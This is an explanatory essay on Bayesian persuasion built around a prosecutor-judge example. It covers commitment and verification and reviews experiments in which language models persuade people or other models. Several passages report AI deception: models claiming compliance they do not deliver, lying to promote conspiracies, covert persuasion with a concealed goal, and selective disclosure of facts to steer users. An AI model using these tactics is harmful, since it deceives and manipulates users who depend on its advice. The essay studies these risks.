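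Suppose the prosecutor can test half the defendants once and the other half twice, and the judge can't tell which are which. If he used the usual blood-group test and showed her a match whenever he had one, about 39 innocent people would have a match to show. Her belief after seeing a match would be 0.44, and she would acquit everyone. So he uses a better test, which matches all the guilty but only 32 percent of the innocent. About 11 of the 35 innocent defendants tested once now have a match, and so do about 19 of the 35 tested twice. With the 30 guilty defendants, that brings him back to 60 convictions.

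Taken at face value, a match on this test would make the judge 57 percent sure of guilt. She lowers that to exactly 50 percent because the match may be the better of two results. The prosecutor can't gain by switching to a weaker test, because she acquits if he shows her anything unexpected.

That threat raises the question of what she may believe after a surprise. In Arieli and Stewart's main theorem, she may believe anything, even that a defendant is innocent when the prosecutor has just proved him guilty. Their 2026 revision adds a version in which she must accept conclusive proof. The courtroom result still holds in that version, because every guilty defendant already has a match and the prosecutor gains nothing by proving guilt another way.

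The theorem shows only that the prosecutor's best outcome is possible. The judge's skepticism could equally well support a different equilibrium, in which she acquits unless he shows her a DNA test. He would then order DNA tests, win 30 convictions and leave her with 100 correct verdicts. Which equilibrium arises depends on what each side expects of the other.

The first condition matters too. Suppose the prosecutor can't test 10 of the 100 defendants, including three guilty ones. He has no results to show the judge for those 10, and she must acquit when he shows nothing, because if she convicted, he would never show her anything. The three guilty defendants go free, so he can convict at most 27 guilty and 27 innocent defendants, only six fewer than if he could test everyone. Arieli and Stewart prove that any chance of having no test lowers the sender's payoff if, as here, there is a state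 in which the best policy never leads to his worst outcome.

Dai and colleagues use stricter rules for the receiver's beliefs and reach a less favorable result for some senders. Their sender runs one public experiment and may then run more in secret. He can be sure of his full payoff only if the public experiment never leaves the receiver with a belief at which the sender would gain by proving good news. The central bank's report does not meet this condition, because when it leaves the firm's belief at 25 percent, the leader would like to investigate further in secret and publish only proof that the economy is good. If the firm is unsure how much he can investigate, it cannot be sure what his silence means.

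Both of the judge's beliefs pass, because at 0 there is no guilt to prove and at 0.5 she already convicts. Dai and colleagues also show that hidden tests do no damage if the receiver knows how many tests the sender can run. If she knows the limit is three, he can run three uninformative tests and show her all of them to prove he is hiding nothing.

### Checking what the sender says

In all these models, the judge can only interpret the evidence she receives. Suppose she can also order a DNA test herself, at some cost. Half of the people she convicts after a match on the prosecutor's usual test are innocent, so she would order the DNA test whenever it costs less than half of what a correct verdict is worth to her. The prosecutor would then get convictions only for the 30 guilty defendants. He does better with a test accurate enough that she doesn't order her own.

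| Cost of checking, in correct verdicts | Judge's belief after a match | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 37.5 | 92.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 33.3 | 96.7 |

The judge never checks, but she gets better evidence because she easily could. Matysková and Montes found in 2023 that a sender facing one receiver may reveal more to deter her from investigating.

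Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, argue that the effect reverses with a large audience. In their model, a sender makes one public statement, and each person decides whether to make the effort to check it. They reason that bold claims attract scrutiny, so as checking gets easier, the sender prefers vaguer statements, which give people less reason to check. If checking becomes easy enough, the sender turns to faking evidence and finally to repression.

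The claim that cheap fact-checking makes public statements vaguer is plausible, but the paper's formulas don't clearly support it. In the model, the sender's loss is smallest when the audience is certain of the truth and, in the worked case, largest when the audience is most uncertain. Taking the concave closure shows that such a sender should reveal everything if he can commit to doing so, however cheap checking is.

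*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) studies a committed sender whose lies the receiver sometimes detects, and finds that he lies more as detection improves. Suppose the prosecutor says "guilty" about every guilty defendant and the judge catches 30 percent of his lies. He can falsely accuse 43 innocent people instead of 30. She catches 13 of these lies and is left with the same 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants as without detection. He can compensate fully in this way until she catches more than 4/7 of his lies. Better detection helps the receiver and hurts the sender only once it passes such a threshold.

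### Is a deployed AI system committed?

An AI system is in one respect more committed than a human adviser, because its developer sets the model's parameters before any particular user asks a question, and the same model then answers many people. Anyone who can ask it enough test questions can measure how often it recommends a product when the product is good and when it is bad. Those two frequencies are an information policy in the sense of the 2011 theorem. Because a car salesman can't face the same customer a thousand times, no one can measure his recommendations this way.

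In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) describes chatbots as following a nested set of "quasi-commitments". Designers make the first in training, and users add others through their prompts. Hila worries that companies seeking more usage will train models to sound fluent and confident rather than to be accurate, leaving users to check the output. The argument is conceptual, and Hila gives no data on how often this happens.

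A fixed policy isn't enough, because the receiver also has to know the policy, and users of AI systems seldom do. Asking the system is an unreliable way to find out. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that AI systems promise to follow instructions about how to carry out a task and then don't follow them. It attributes this to training on human ratings, which reward text that makes users believe the system complied. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) has a language model announce its information policy during the conversation, but nothing binds the model to follow it.

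Operators can also change the policy by replacing the model, rewriting its standing instructions or treating some users differently, often without anyone outside noticing. Suppose a shopping assistant covers 100 products, 30 of them good, and recommends all of the good ones and 30 of the bad. If its operator earns the same commission on every sale, it has no reason to change which 60 products the assistant recommends, so publishing the total would be enough to hold it to the policy. If bad products pay a higher commission, the operator is in the used-car dealer's position. It could have the assistant recommend 60 bad products and no good ones without changing the total. A shopper who trusted the old policy would then make 10 right decisions in 100, whereas she would make 70 if she never bought anything.

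Smaller changes would be harder to notice. Under the 4/7 rule, the operator could have the assistant recommend the product to 43 percent of shoppers regardless of quality and still make all 60 sales, provided its other answers were perfectly accurate. An assistant that runs many searches and shows only the most favorable result resembles Arieli and Stewart's sender, who needs no commitment.

A deployed system is therefore partly committed, to a degree that its users can't easily observe. Weak commitment reduces a sender's influence only when the receiver suspects it and discounts his messages. A user who overestimates the system's honesty will keep following its advice, and she can end up worse off than if she had never asked.

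## 2023–2026: language models as senders

In text conversations, language models now change people's minds more effectively than the human experts researchers have tested against them. Most of this persuasion falls outside the 2011 theorem. Experiments with AI persuaders usually measure how far average opinion moves, but no sender could expect to move the average if everyone were fully rational, like the judge.

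A few research groups have set language models to play something close to the prosecutor's game, usually with another model as the receiver.

### A model as prosecutor

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns three textbook examples into games played in ordinary language. One is the courtroom example, with a prior probability of guilt of 0.30. In another, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong, and wants as many as possible to be hired. His best policy is to recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones.

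In Li and colleagues' setup, one language model writes the messages and another decides how to act on them. A program searches for better instructions to give the two models, such as what tone to take or how much detail to include, without retraining either one. It estimates how each set of instructions for the sender does against each set for the receiver. It then uses a language model to write instructions that would do better against the other side's current mix of instructions, adds them to the list and repeats until neither side improves. To represent commitment, the program shows the receiver the sender's instructions.

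Li and colleagues had the prosecutor choose what to present from existing evidence, because they found designing an investigation too hard to put into words. In the simplest version, the sender learned to describe guilty defendants and strong students truthfully every time, as the theory requires, and to misdescribe some innocent defendants and weak students.

When Li and colleagues removed the commitment step, the sender lied about as often as before. This result fits the theory poorly, because without commitment the judge should ignore the prosecutor and acquit everyone. They suggest that a sender who meets many receivers in turn stays credible to protect its reputation. Alternatively, the receiving model may have made little use of the policy it was shown.

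They also ran a version in which the same receiver stayed for several rounds and remembered the earlier ones. The sender was fairly honest at first, then lied more when lying brought better results. After the receiver retaliated, the sender settled on a fairly low rate of lying.

### Training a model to persuade another model

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses claims from debate websites and similar collections. The receiver, a small model (Llama-3.1-8B), rates each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The sender tries to raise that rating, either with one message or over three rounds.

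Cheng and You also used about 2,700 examples to train a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model makes similar ones more often. The reward was the rise in the receiver's support.

| Sender | Average gain, one message | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after training | 0.03 | 0.38 |
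| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

The trained model also did better against two receivers it had not trained with, so it had learned more than one model's weaknesses. With three rounds, its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen2.5-7B.

How far the receiver moved depended more on the choice of receiver than on the choice of sender. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by 0.23 points and Mistral by 1.48. Even the untrained 3B model moved Mistral by 1.21.

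Gains this large suggest that the receiver isn't a good Bayesian. If its stated position rose in a straight line with its belief, as the judge's fines did in an earlier example, no policy known to the receiver could raise its average position. Because the stated position moves in steps along a seven-point scale, some gain is possible even with a Bayesian receiver. But this receiver never learns the sender's policy, so it can't discount the messages properly. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational receivers. They had 45 people review 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, and the reviewers generally found Llama's changes of position reasonable in direction and size.

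### Announcing a policy in conversation

The persuader in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* tells the receiver how honest it is as part of its pitch. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80 percent chance that he is lying about it. Similarly, the prosecutor would tell the judge that he calls 3/7 of innocent defendants guilty.

The persuader can depart from the policy it states, but the models playing the receiver usually accepted it. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V3.1 as the persuader, averaged over several receiving models. In the middle column, the persuader knows the receiver's prior and payoffs, and the receiver knows its own payoffs. In the last column, both have to infer this information from a description of the situation.

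| Type of message | Numbers given | Numbers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| States a policy and shows the calculation | 98% | 87% |
| States a policy in everyday language | 83% | 96% |
| Simple appeal | 58% | 84% |
| Appeal using rhetorical techniques | 56% | 86% |

Stating a policy helped most when the numbers were available. But the comparison can't show how much knowing about the receiver helped the persuader, because when the persuader lost the numbers, the receiver lost them too, and it then accepted 84 percent of even the simple appeals.

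A further test varied the calculations in the messages. Receivers that knew about Bayesian persuasion accepted 80 percent of messages with correct calculations and 56 percent of those with wrong ones, so they noticed some errors. But they also accepted 75 percent of messages whose calculations had nothing to do with the decision. Much of the effect may therefore come from numbers making a message seem authoritative.

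Training on about 1,700 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.1 also raised a very small model's success rate with calculated messages. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, went from 51 to 95 percent. The evidence from people is thinner. In blind comparisons, 25 AI researchers preferred the messages that stated a policy 63 percent of the time, but they rated the messages and did not make the decisions.

### Choosing which true facts to show

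The prosecutor in the 2011 model can design any test he likes, but many real persuaders have a fixed set of facts and can only choose which to mention. Their problem is harder to solve because the effect of one fact can depend on which others the receiver has heard. With 4 facts there are 16 possible selections, and with 40 there are more than a trillion.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why Is Persuasion Hard?*, proved that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, so no known method is quick in every large case. Li and colleagues note the other half of the result, that a persuasive message is easy to adopt once someone else has found it. A persuader with more computing power may therefore find selections of true facts that other people would never have found. A receiver who wants to know why she heard these facts and not others may face the same hard search.

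The proof concerns the hardest cases. A computer can easily solve small cases, and a persuader doesn't need the best possible selection to do well.

### When the persuader can see the target's beliefs

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much it helps a persuader to know the target's beliefs and values. They wanted to know whether a model could plan what to say using "theory of mind", which means understanding people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires.

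In their game, the target chooses among three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal may raise or lower three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target knows five. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

In a simplified version of their example, the target values safety, speed and trust equally. She gives a proposal one point for each of these it raises and subtracts one for each it lowers. She doesn't know that proposal A raises speed, that B raises both speed and trust, or that C lowers safety.

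| Proposal | Score at first | After hearing about A's speed and C's safety | After hearing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Her choice | C | A | B |

If the persuader tells the receiver nothing, she chooses C. If he tells her everything, she chooses B, the best proposal for her. He wins only if he mentions the right two facts and leaves out the facts about B. All 100 games that Moore and colleagues used had this structure.

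A persuader who picks facts at random seldom wins. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. If he states n facts at random, with repeats allowed, his chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the second is the chance that both necessary ones then come up. The product peaks at about 7.5 percent when n = 6. Moore and colleagues used 10 percent as the chance level in their first experiment and 7.5 percent in the later ones.

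The AI persuader was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the others it had to ask or work it out. In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given what it knew, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. In the second, people played the target with assigned values. In the third, people acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

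| Target | Persuader | Beliefs and values hidden | Beliefs and values shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | people | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | people | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | people | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 won almost two thirds of games when it could see the target's beliefs and values, but did no better than chance when it couldn't. This was partly because o3 asked too few questions before stating facts, and in this game extra facts can make persuasion fail. When the information was hidden, human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and stated 2.5 facts per game, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and stated 5.3 facts.

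o3 needed the information much less when persuading people. With assigned values and hidden information, it asked fewer than one question every two games and still won 51 percent. The same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2 percent of those games. People often volunteered what they knew and wanted. When two proposals looked equally good, they could side with the persuader, but the program always kept its first choice.

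Given what they had heard, the targets almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice, and in 19 percent of games they chose a better one. But they seldom chose the best proposal. They earned $1 each time they did, and their bonuses averaged 9 cents.

Of the differences in the table, only o3's lead over human persuaders when the information was visible is statistically clear in both experiments with human targets. The 94 percent comes from 18 games, and o3's improvement from 43 to 94 percent is not significant under looser rules about which games to count. Moore and colleagues dropped more than 400 of the 835 games they collected in the two experiments because the target's first choice didn't match her values.

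The program is also naive, which makes it easier to persuade than the judge. A suspicious receiver would notice that a persuader who talks about A and C has said nothing about B, and might suspect that B is the better choice. So o3's 65 percent measures how well it can select facts for a receiver who doesn't suspect it of doing so.

The 6 percent figure is for o3, a model from April 2025. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, had failed in the same way, but models have since become much better at tasks with many steps, so newer ones may be better at drawing out a target's beliefs. A system may not need to draw them out if it stores a user's past conversations, which puts it closer to the condition in which o3 could see what the target knew and wanted.

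### Persuasion by quantity of information

The largest comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The AI didn't receive a profile of these people. In three of the experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

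| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, Hackenburg and colleagues let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Among people who at first opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

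The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The average number of such claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75 percent. Participants were poor at spotting the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

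These are correlations between groups, and the restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiments don't prove that each extra claim persuades. But they suggest that understanding the individual mattered less than having a lot to say. In 71 percent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, but they were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts.

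In the fourth experiment, the AI also drew larger donations than canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

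### Why personalization adds so little

The same group had tested personalization directly in survey experiments published in 2025, in which 76,977 people each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. Tailoring arguments to data about the individual added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect on average. Training a model specifically for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27 percent.

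This seems to conflict with the courtroom example, where learning each judge's threshold raised the prosecutor's average from 30 convictions to 66. But a judge makes a yes-or-no decision, so the prosecutor benefits from knowing exactly how much evidence is enough to convict. When a person rates her agreement from 0 to 100, she can move by any amount, and the sender has no threshold to aim at. A person's age or politics is also a poor guide to how much evidence she would need before acting.

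The surveys therefore give good reason to doubt that personal data makes political arguments much more convincing. They are weaker evidence about a sender who knows what would make a particular customer buy. Moore and colleagues' game is closer to that case because the target has to pick one proposal. In that game, information about the target helped o3 most when the target responded only to relevant facts.

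### False claims and hidden motives

Unlike the prosecutor, a language model can lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the models were allowed to lie, they could raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than people who heard the case against it did.

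The models were far less effective at promoting conspiracies when told to use only accurate information, so in this setting, choosing among true facts was a weak substitute for lying. Later corrections could also undo the effect of the models' arguments. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

The prosecutor's motive is also public, whereas in many experiments people have to guess the chatbot's goal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK. Some saw only a label saying that the chat was AI-generated, while others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning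 before the conversation also reduced persuasion. One of its studies also told some participants the specific motives of the model they would talk to.

These results suggest that part of the persuasion in other experiments, unlike the prosecutor's, depends on people not allowing for the persuader's aim.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Language models have shown strong persuasive effects in surveys, but there is so far no clear evidence of large effects elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the best models persuade people better than experts do in studies but argues that there is no evidence of this outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks this ability may be hard to turn into real influence. The UK AI Security Institute, in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence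 people?* (2026), lists reports of extremist groups using AI for recruitment and of influence operations using it to write in many languages, but points out that these cases don't show how well the persuasion works.

A field experiment suggests one reason for the gap. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

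| Treatment | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes differ. The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the covert chatbot. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because users don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument about politics.

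The covert chatbot had information on which side each person was on and eight weeks to persuade them, but these advantages gained it very little. The two treatments also differed in how much each person heard about the policy, so the result doesn't show that hiding the aim made the arguments weaker. A one-point shift could still matter in a close vote if a widely used chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction.

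Commercial advice may be different. Someone who asks a shopping assistant which product to buy raises the subject herself, wants an answer and is about to decide. If the assistant knows how sure she needs to be before she buys, it is in much the same position as the prosecutor.

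## What protects a receiver whose beliefs are known

Being on guard against such an assistant keeps a shopper from being fooled on average, but the assistant can still steer her. The same is true of the judge, who already knows the prosecutor's motive, his test and its error rate. None of the reports she gets is false, and she draws the right conclusion from each, so she makes no mistake that more suspicion could correct.

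### What vigilance demands

Vigilance helps the receiver more when she has to infer what the sender left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he doesn't have to tell the buyer everything he knows. *Filtered Evidence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines filtered evidence as evidence someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

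Suppose the prosecutor has several independent clues about a defendant. Each clue points to guilt with probability 2/3 if the defendant is guilty and 1/3 if he is innocent. The prosecutor shows the judge only the three clues that point to guilt.

| Clues he had | Clues he hid | Correct belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.30 |

The judge sees the same three clues in every row, but she should convict in the first two and acquit in the others. If she doesn't know how many clues the prosecutor had, she needs a probability for each possible number. He may also have used a different rule to choose the clues, such as leaving out a weak one that would have made his case look thin. She then needs a probability for each rule he might be following.

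Abram Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) shows how demanding this is. It describes a listener who has consistent beliefs, is sure the speaker never lies, and gives some probability to every rule a computer could use to choose his statements. No computer program can calculate her beliefs, because she must believe a statement at least as strongly as she expects the speaker to make it. Her predictions of what he will say therefore have to fit her views on everything he might mention. Real listeners can consider only a few rules, and may leave out the one the speaker is using.

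A judge who knows the prosecutor's policy avoids this problem, but she still gets only 70 verdicts right. To do better, she has to change what the prosecutor gains from each test he might order.

### Evidence of her own

Suppose the judge has a test of her own that is right 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the prosecutor's. The prosecutor knows how accurate her test is but never sees the results. Without his evidence, she convicts the 38 defendants who test positive and gets 80 verdicts right.

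The blood-group test would now reduce the prosecutor's convictions from 38 to 30. It matches all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, and the judge's own test comes back positive for 24 of the guilty and 6 of the innocent in that group. She convicts those 30 people and gets 88 verdicts right. The blood-group test clears eight innocent people whom she would have convicted using her own test alone.

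His best test now flags 4/9 of the guilty and 1/21 of the innocent, about 17 of the 100 people. Each of them is 80 percent likely to be guilty, just enough for her to convict even if her own test is negative. The other 83 are each 20 percent likely to be guilty, just enough for her to convict the 27 who test positive on her test. He gets about 43 convictions instead of 60, and she gets 80 verdicts right.

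His evidence still adds nothing to her score, but he can now raise convictions only from 38 to 43. This limit holds only if she keeps her results private. If he saw them before choosing his test, he could leave the 38 positives alone and design a test for the 62 negatives. Six of those 62 are guilty, so he could get 12 convicted, for a total of 50. An AI system that can read a user's notes would have a similar advantage.

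A less accurate private test can help her more.

| Accuracy of her own test | Convictions without him | Convictions with him | Correct verdicts without him | Correct verdicts with him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 60% | 0 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| 70% | 42 | 42.9 | 70 | 87.1 |
| 80% | 38 | 43.3 | 80 | 80 |
| 90% | 34 | 38.5 | 90 | 90 |

A test that is right 60 percent of the time never changes the judge's verdict when she uses it alone. But if the prosecutor's evidence left her at even odds of guilt, a negative test result would make her acquit. He therefore does best with evidence strong enough that she convicts even after a negative result, which gives her ten more correct verdicts.

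Once the judge's test is right more than about 71 percent of the time, the prosecutor does better if he stops trying to overcome every negative result and relies on her false positives to get some innocent defendants convicted. As a result, she gets fewer verdicts right with an 80 percent accurate test than with a 70 percent accurate one.

### A standard fixed in advance

The judge could also announce, before the prosecutor chooses a test, that she will convict only if her belief in guilt is at least 0.9. Her own threshold is still 0.5, because she thinks convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, but she commits to a stricter one. The prosecutor can then get only 33 people convicted, including three or four innocent ones, and the judge gets almost 97 verdicts right.

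A judge who binds herself to a standard of 0.9 gains because she demands more certainty than she needs, so a judge whose own threshold is already 0.9 would gain nothing. If the first judge also has a private test that is right 80 percent of the time, the prosecutor gets about 31 convictions and the judge gets 99 verdicts right.

But she has to keep to the standard even when breaking it would improve her score. The table shows what happens if the prosecutor ignores her announcement and offers a weaker test that matches all the guilty.

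| Her belief after a match | People matched | Correct verdicts if she keeps to 0.9 | Correct verdicts if she gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 37.5 | 70 | 92.5 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

If the prosecutor offers the test that leaves her at 0.8, she loses more than 22 correct verdicts by keeping her word. If he expects her to give in, he has no reason to offer even that much. He orders the blood-group test, perhaps with a small margin, so her announcement achieves nothing.

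The test the prosecutor most wants is also the one the judge loses least by refusing. At a belief of 0.51, keeping to her standard means about one fewer correct verdict per 100 defendants. If refusing persuades him to meet the standard in future, she gains almost 27 correct verdicts per 100 from then on. A judge who expects to see him again therefore has good reason to keep to her standard. A shopper making a single purchase doesn't, and would need something else to commit her to a standard, such as an employer's purchasing rules.

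The standard must also be public, because a prosecutor who doesn't know about it orders his usual test, and the judge then acquits everyone. A strict standard also hurts her when the evidence comes from a source that can't respond to it. With a fixed test that is right 80 percent of the time, her belief that a defendant is guilty never rises above 0.63, so under the strict standard she acquits everyone and gets 70 out of 100 verdicts right instead of 80.

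### An opponent in court

The judge doesn't have to bind herself if someone else has a reason to supply what the prosecutor leaves out. In keynote slides, Gentzkow and Kamenica note that a long tradition in political and legal thought holds that competition among persuaders increases information. They give media ownership regulation, First Amendment law and adversarial courts as examples.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defense attorney who loses 1 for every conviction. The two lawyers choose their tests at the same time, and the judge sees which tests they chose and all the results.

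Suppose the prosecutor chooses the blood-group test. The defense attorney would want a DNA test for the 60 people who match, because it would free 30 of them. In general, the defense gains from more evidence when the judge would convict someone who might be innocent, and the prosecutor gains when she would acquit someone who might be guilty. One of them therefore has a reason to add evidence until she is certain. In the only equilibrium, she learns everything and gets all 100 verdicts right, even if neither lawyer cares about the truth.

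In general, when there are several senders, an equilibrium can leave the receiver with a belief only if every sender's payoff curve touches its concave closure there. At any other belief, some sender would gain by adding evidence. The others can't stop him, because a sender can add to what his rivals reveal but can't take anything away.

### When rivals agree

Competition helps the judge less when the rivals share an interest. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a terrorist has confessed, and the judge should convict only if the CIA obtained the confession legally. Both lawyers know that terrorist groups will use whatever the trial reveals about torture to train their members. The lawyers want different verdicts, but neither wants to inform these groups.

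How much they reveal depends on c, the weight each lawyer puts on this harm. For c between 4 and 25, the judge's belief can't end up strictly between ½ − 1/√c and ½ + 1/√c. If c is 16, that rules out beliefs between 0.25 and 0.75. With a prior of 0.30, the least informative equilibrium leaves her belief at 0.75 in 10 of 100 cases and at 0.25 in the other 90. She gets 75 of the 100 verdicts right, compared with 70 if the prosecutor were alone and 100 if the lawyers shared no interest.

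Companies in the same industry may share an interest in hiding faults that all their products have. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two firms whose products are either both good or both bad, unless only the second firm's product is good. Each firm wants the customer to buy its product, but both gain if she thinks both products are good rather than both bad. In equilibrium she always learns whether only the second product is good. If that isn't the case, she may not learn whether both are good or both are bad.

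Competition can even hurt the receiver. Suppose she faces an important question and a trivial one, and two senders with identical preferences want her to know the answer to the important question but not the trivial one. If both reveal the answer to the trivial question, neither can undo this alone. Neither gains by adding the answer to the important question, so she may never hear it. A single sender would have told her only the answer to the important question.

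In a companion paper from 2017, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can increase or reduce the information that senders reveal. Competition is guaranteed to leave the receiver with at least as much information as collusion would, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender can, on his own, bring about any outcome more informative than what the others reveal. The condition fails if, for example, only the prosecutor has access to the crime scene.

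Two rivals may also be too few if each can reveal facts only about his own offer. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, study senders who compete for one customer by disclosing the quality of their proposals. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, but approaches full disclosure only as that number goes to infinity.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the receiver can process every message without effort, so no sender can hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. This assumption is doubtful when the senders are AI systems that can produce several times as many claims per minute as a human expert. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment with people, two competing senders did reveal more information in total than a single sender.

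### Competition among AI providers

Unlike the two lawyers, AI companies seldom have exactly opposite goals. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a user can do well with several AI providers, none of which shares her goals. In one version of their model, each provider commits to a conversation policy, much as a company does when it deploys a fixed model. The user evaluates all the policies and picks the provider that serves her best.

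Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs must match the user's payoff, apart from a constant:

w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c = u(a, y), to within ε

Here u is the user's payoff from action a in state y, Uᵢ is provider i's payoff, and c is the constant. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Geometrically, the user's payoff must lie close to the convex hull of the providers' payoffs, the set of all their weighted averages.

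Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each company's payoff is the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its drug. Whichever drug she prescribes, exactly one company gets the bonus. The average of their payoffs is therefore always the patient's health plus 0.1, so the condition holds exactly.

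To prove this, suppose the doctor does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Either company could then get her to switch to its model by offering the aligned model's policy. If neither wants to, each company must do at least as well now as it would under that policy, so their average payoff is also at least as high. But that average differs from the doctor's payoff only by a constant, so she can't be doing worse. If the condition holds only to within ε, she can lose at most 2ε.

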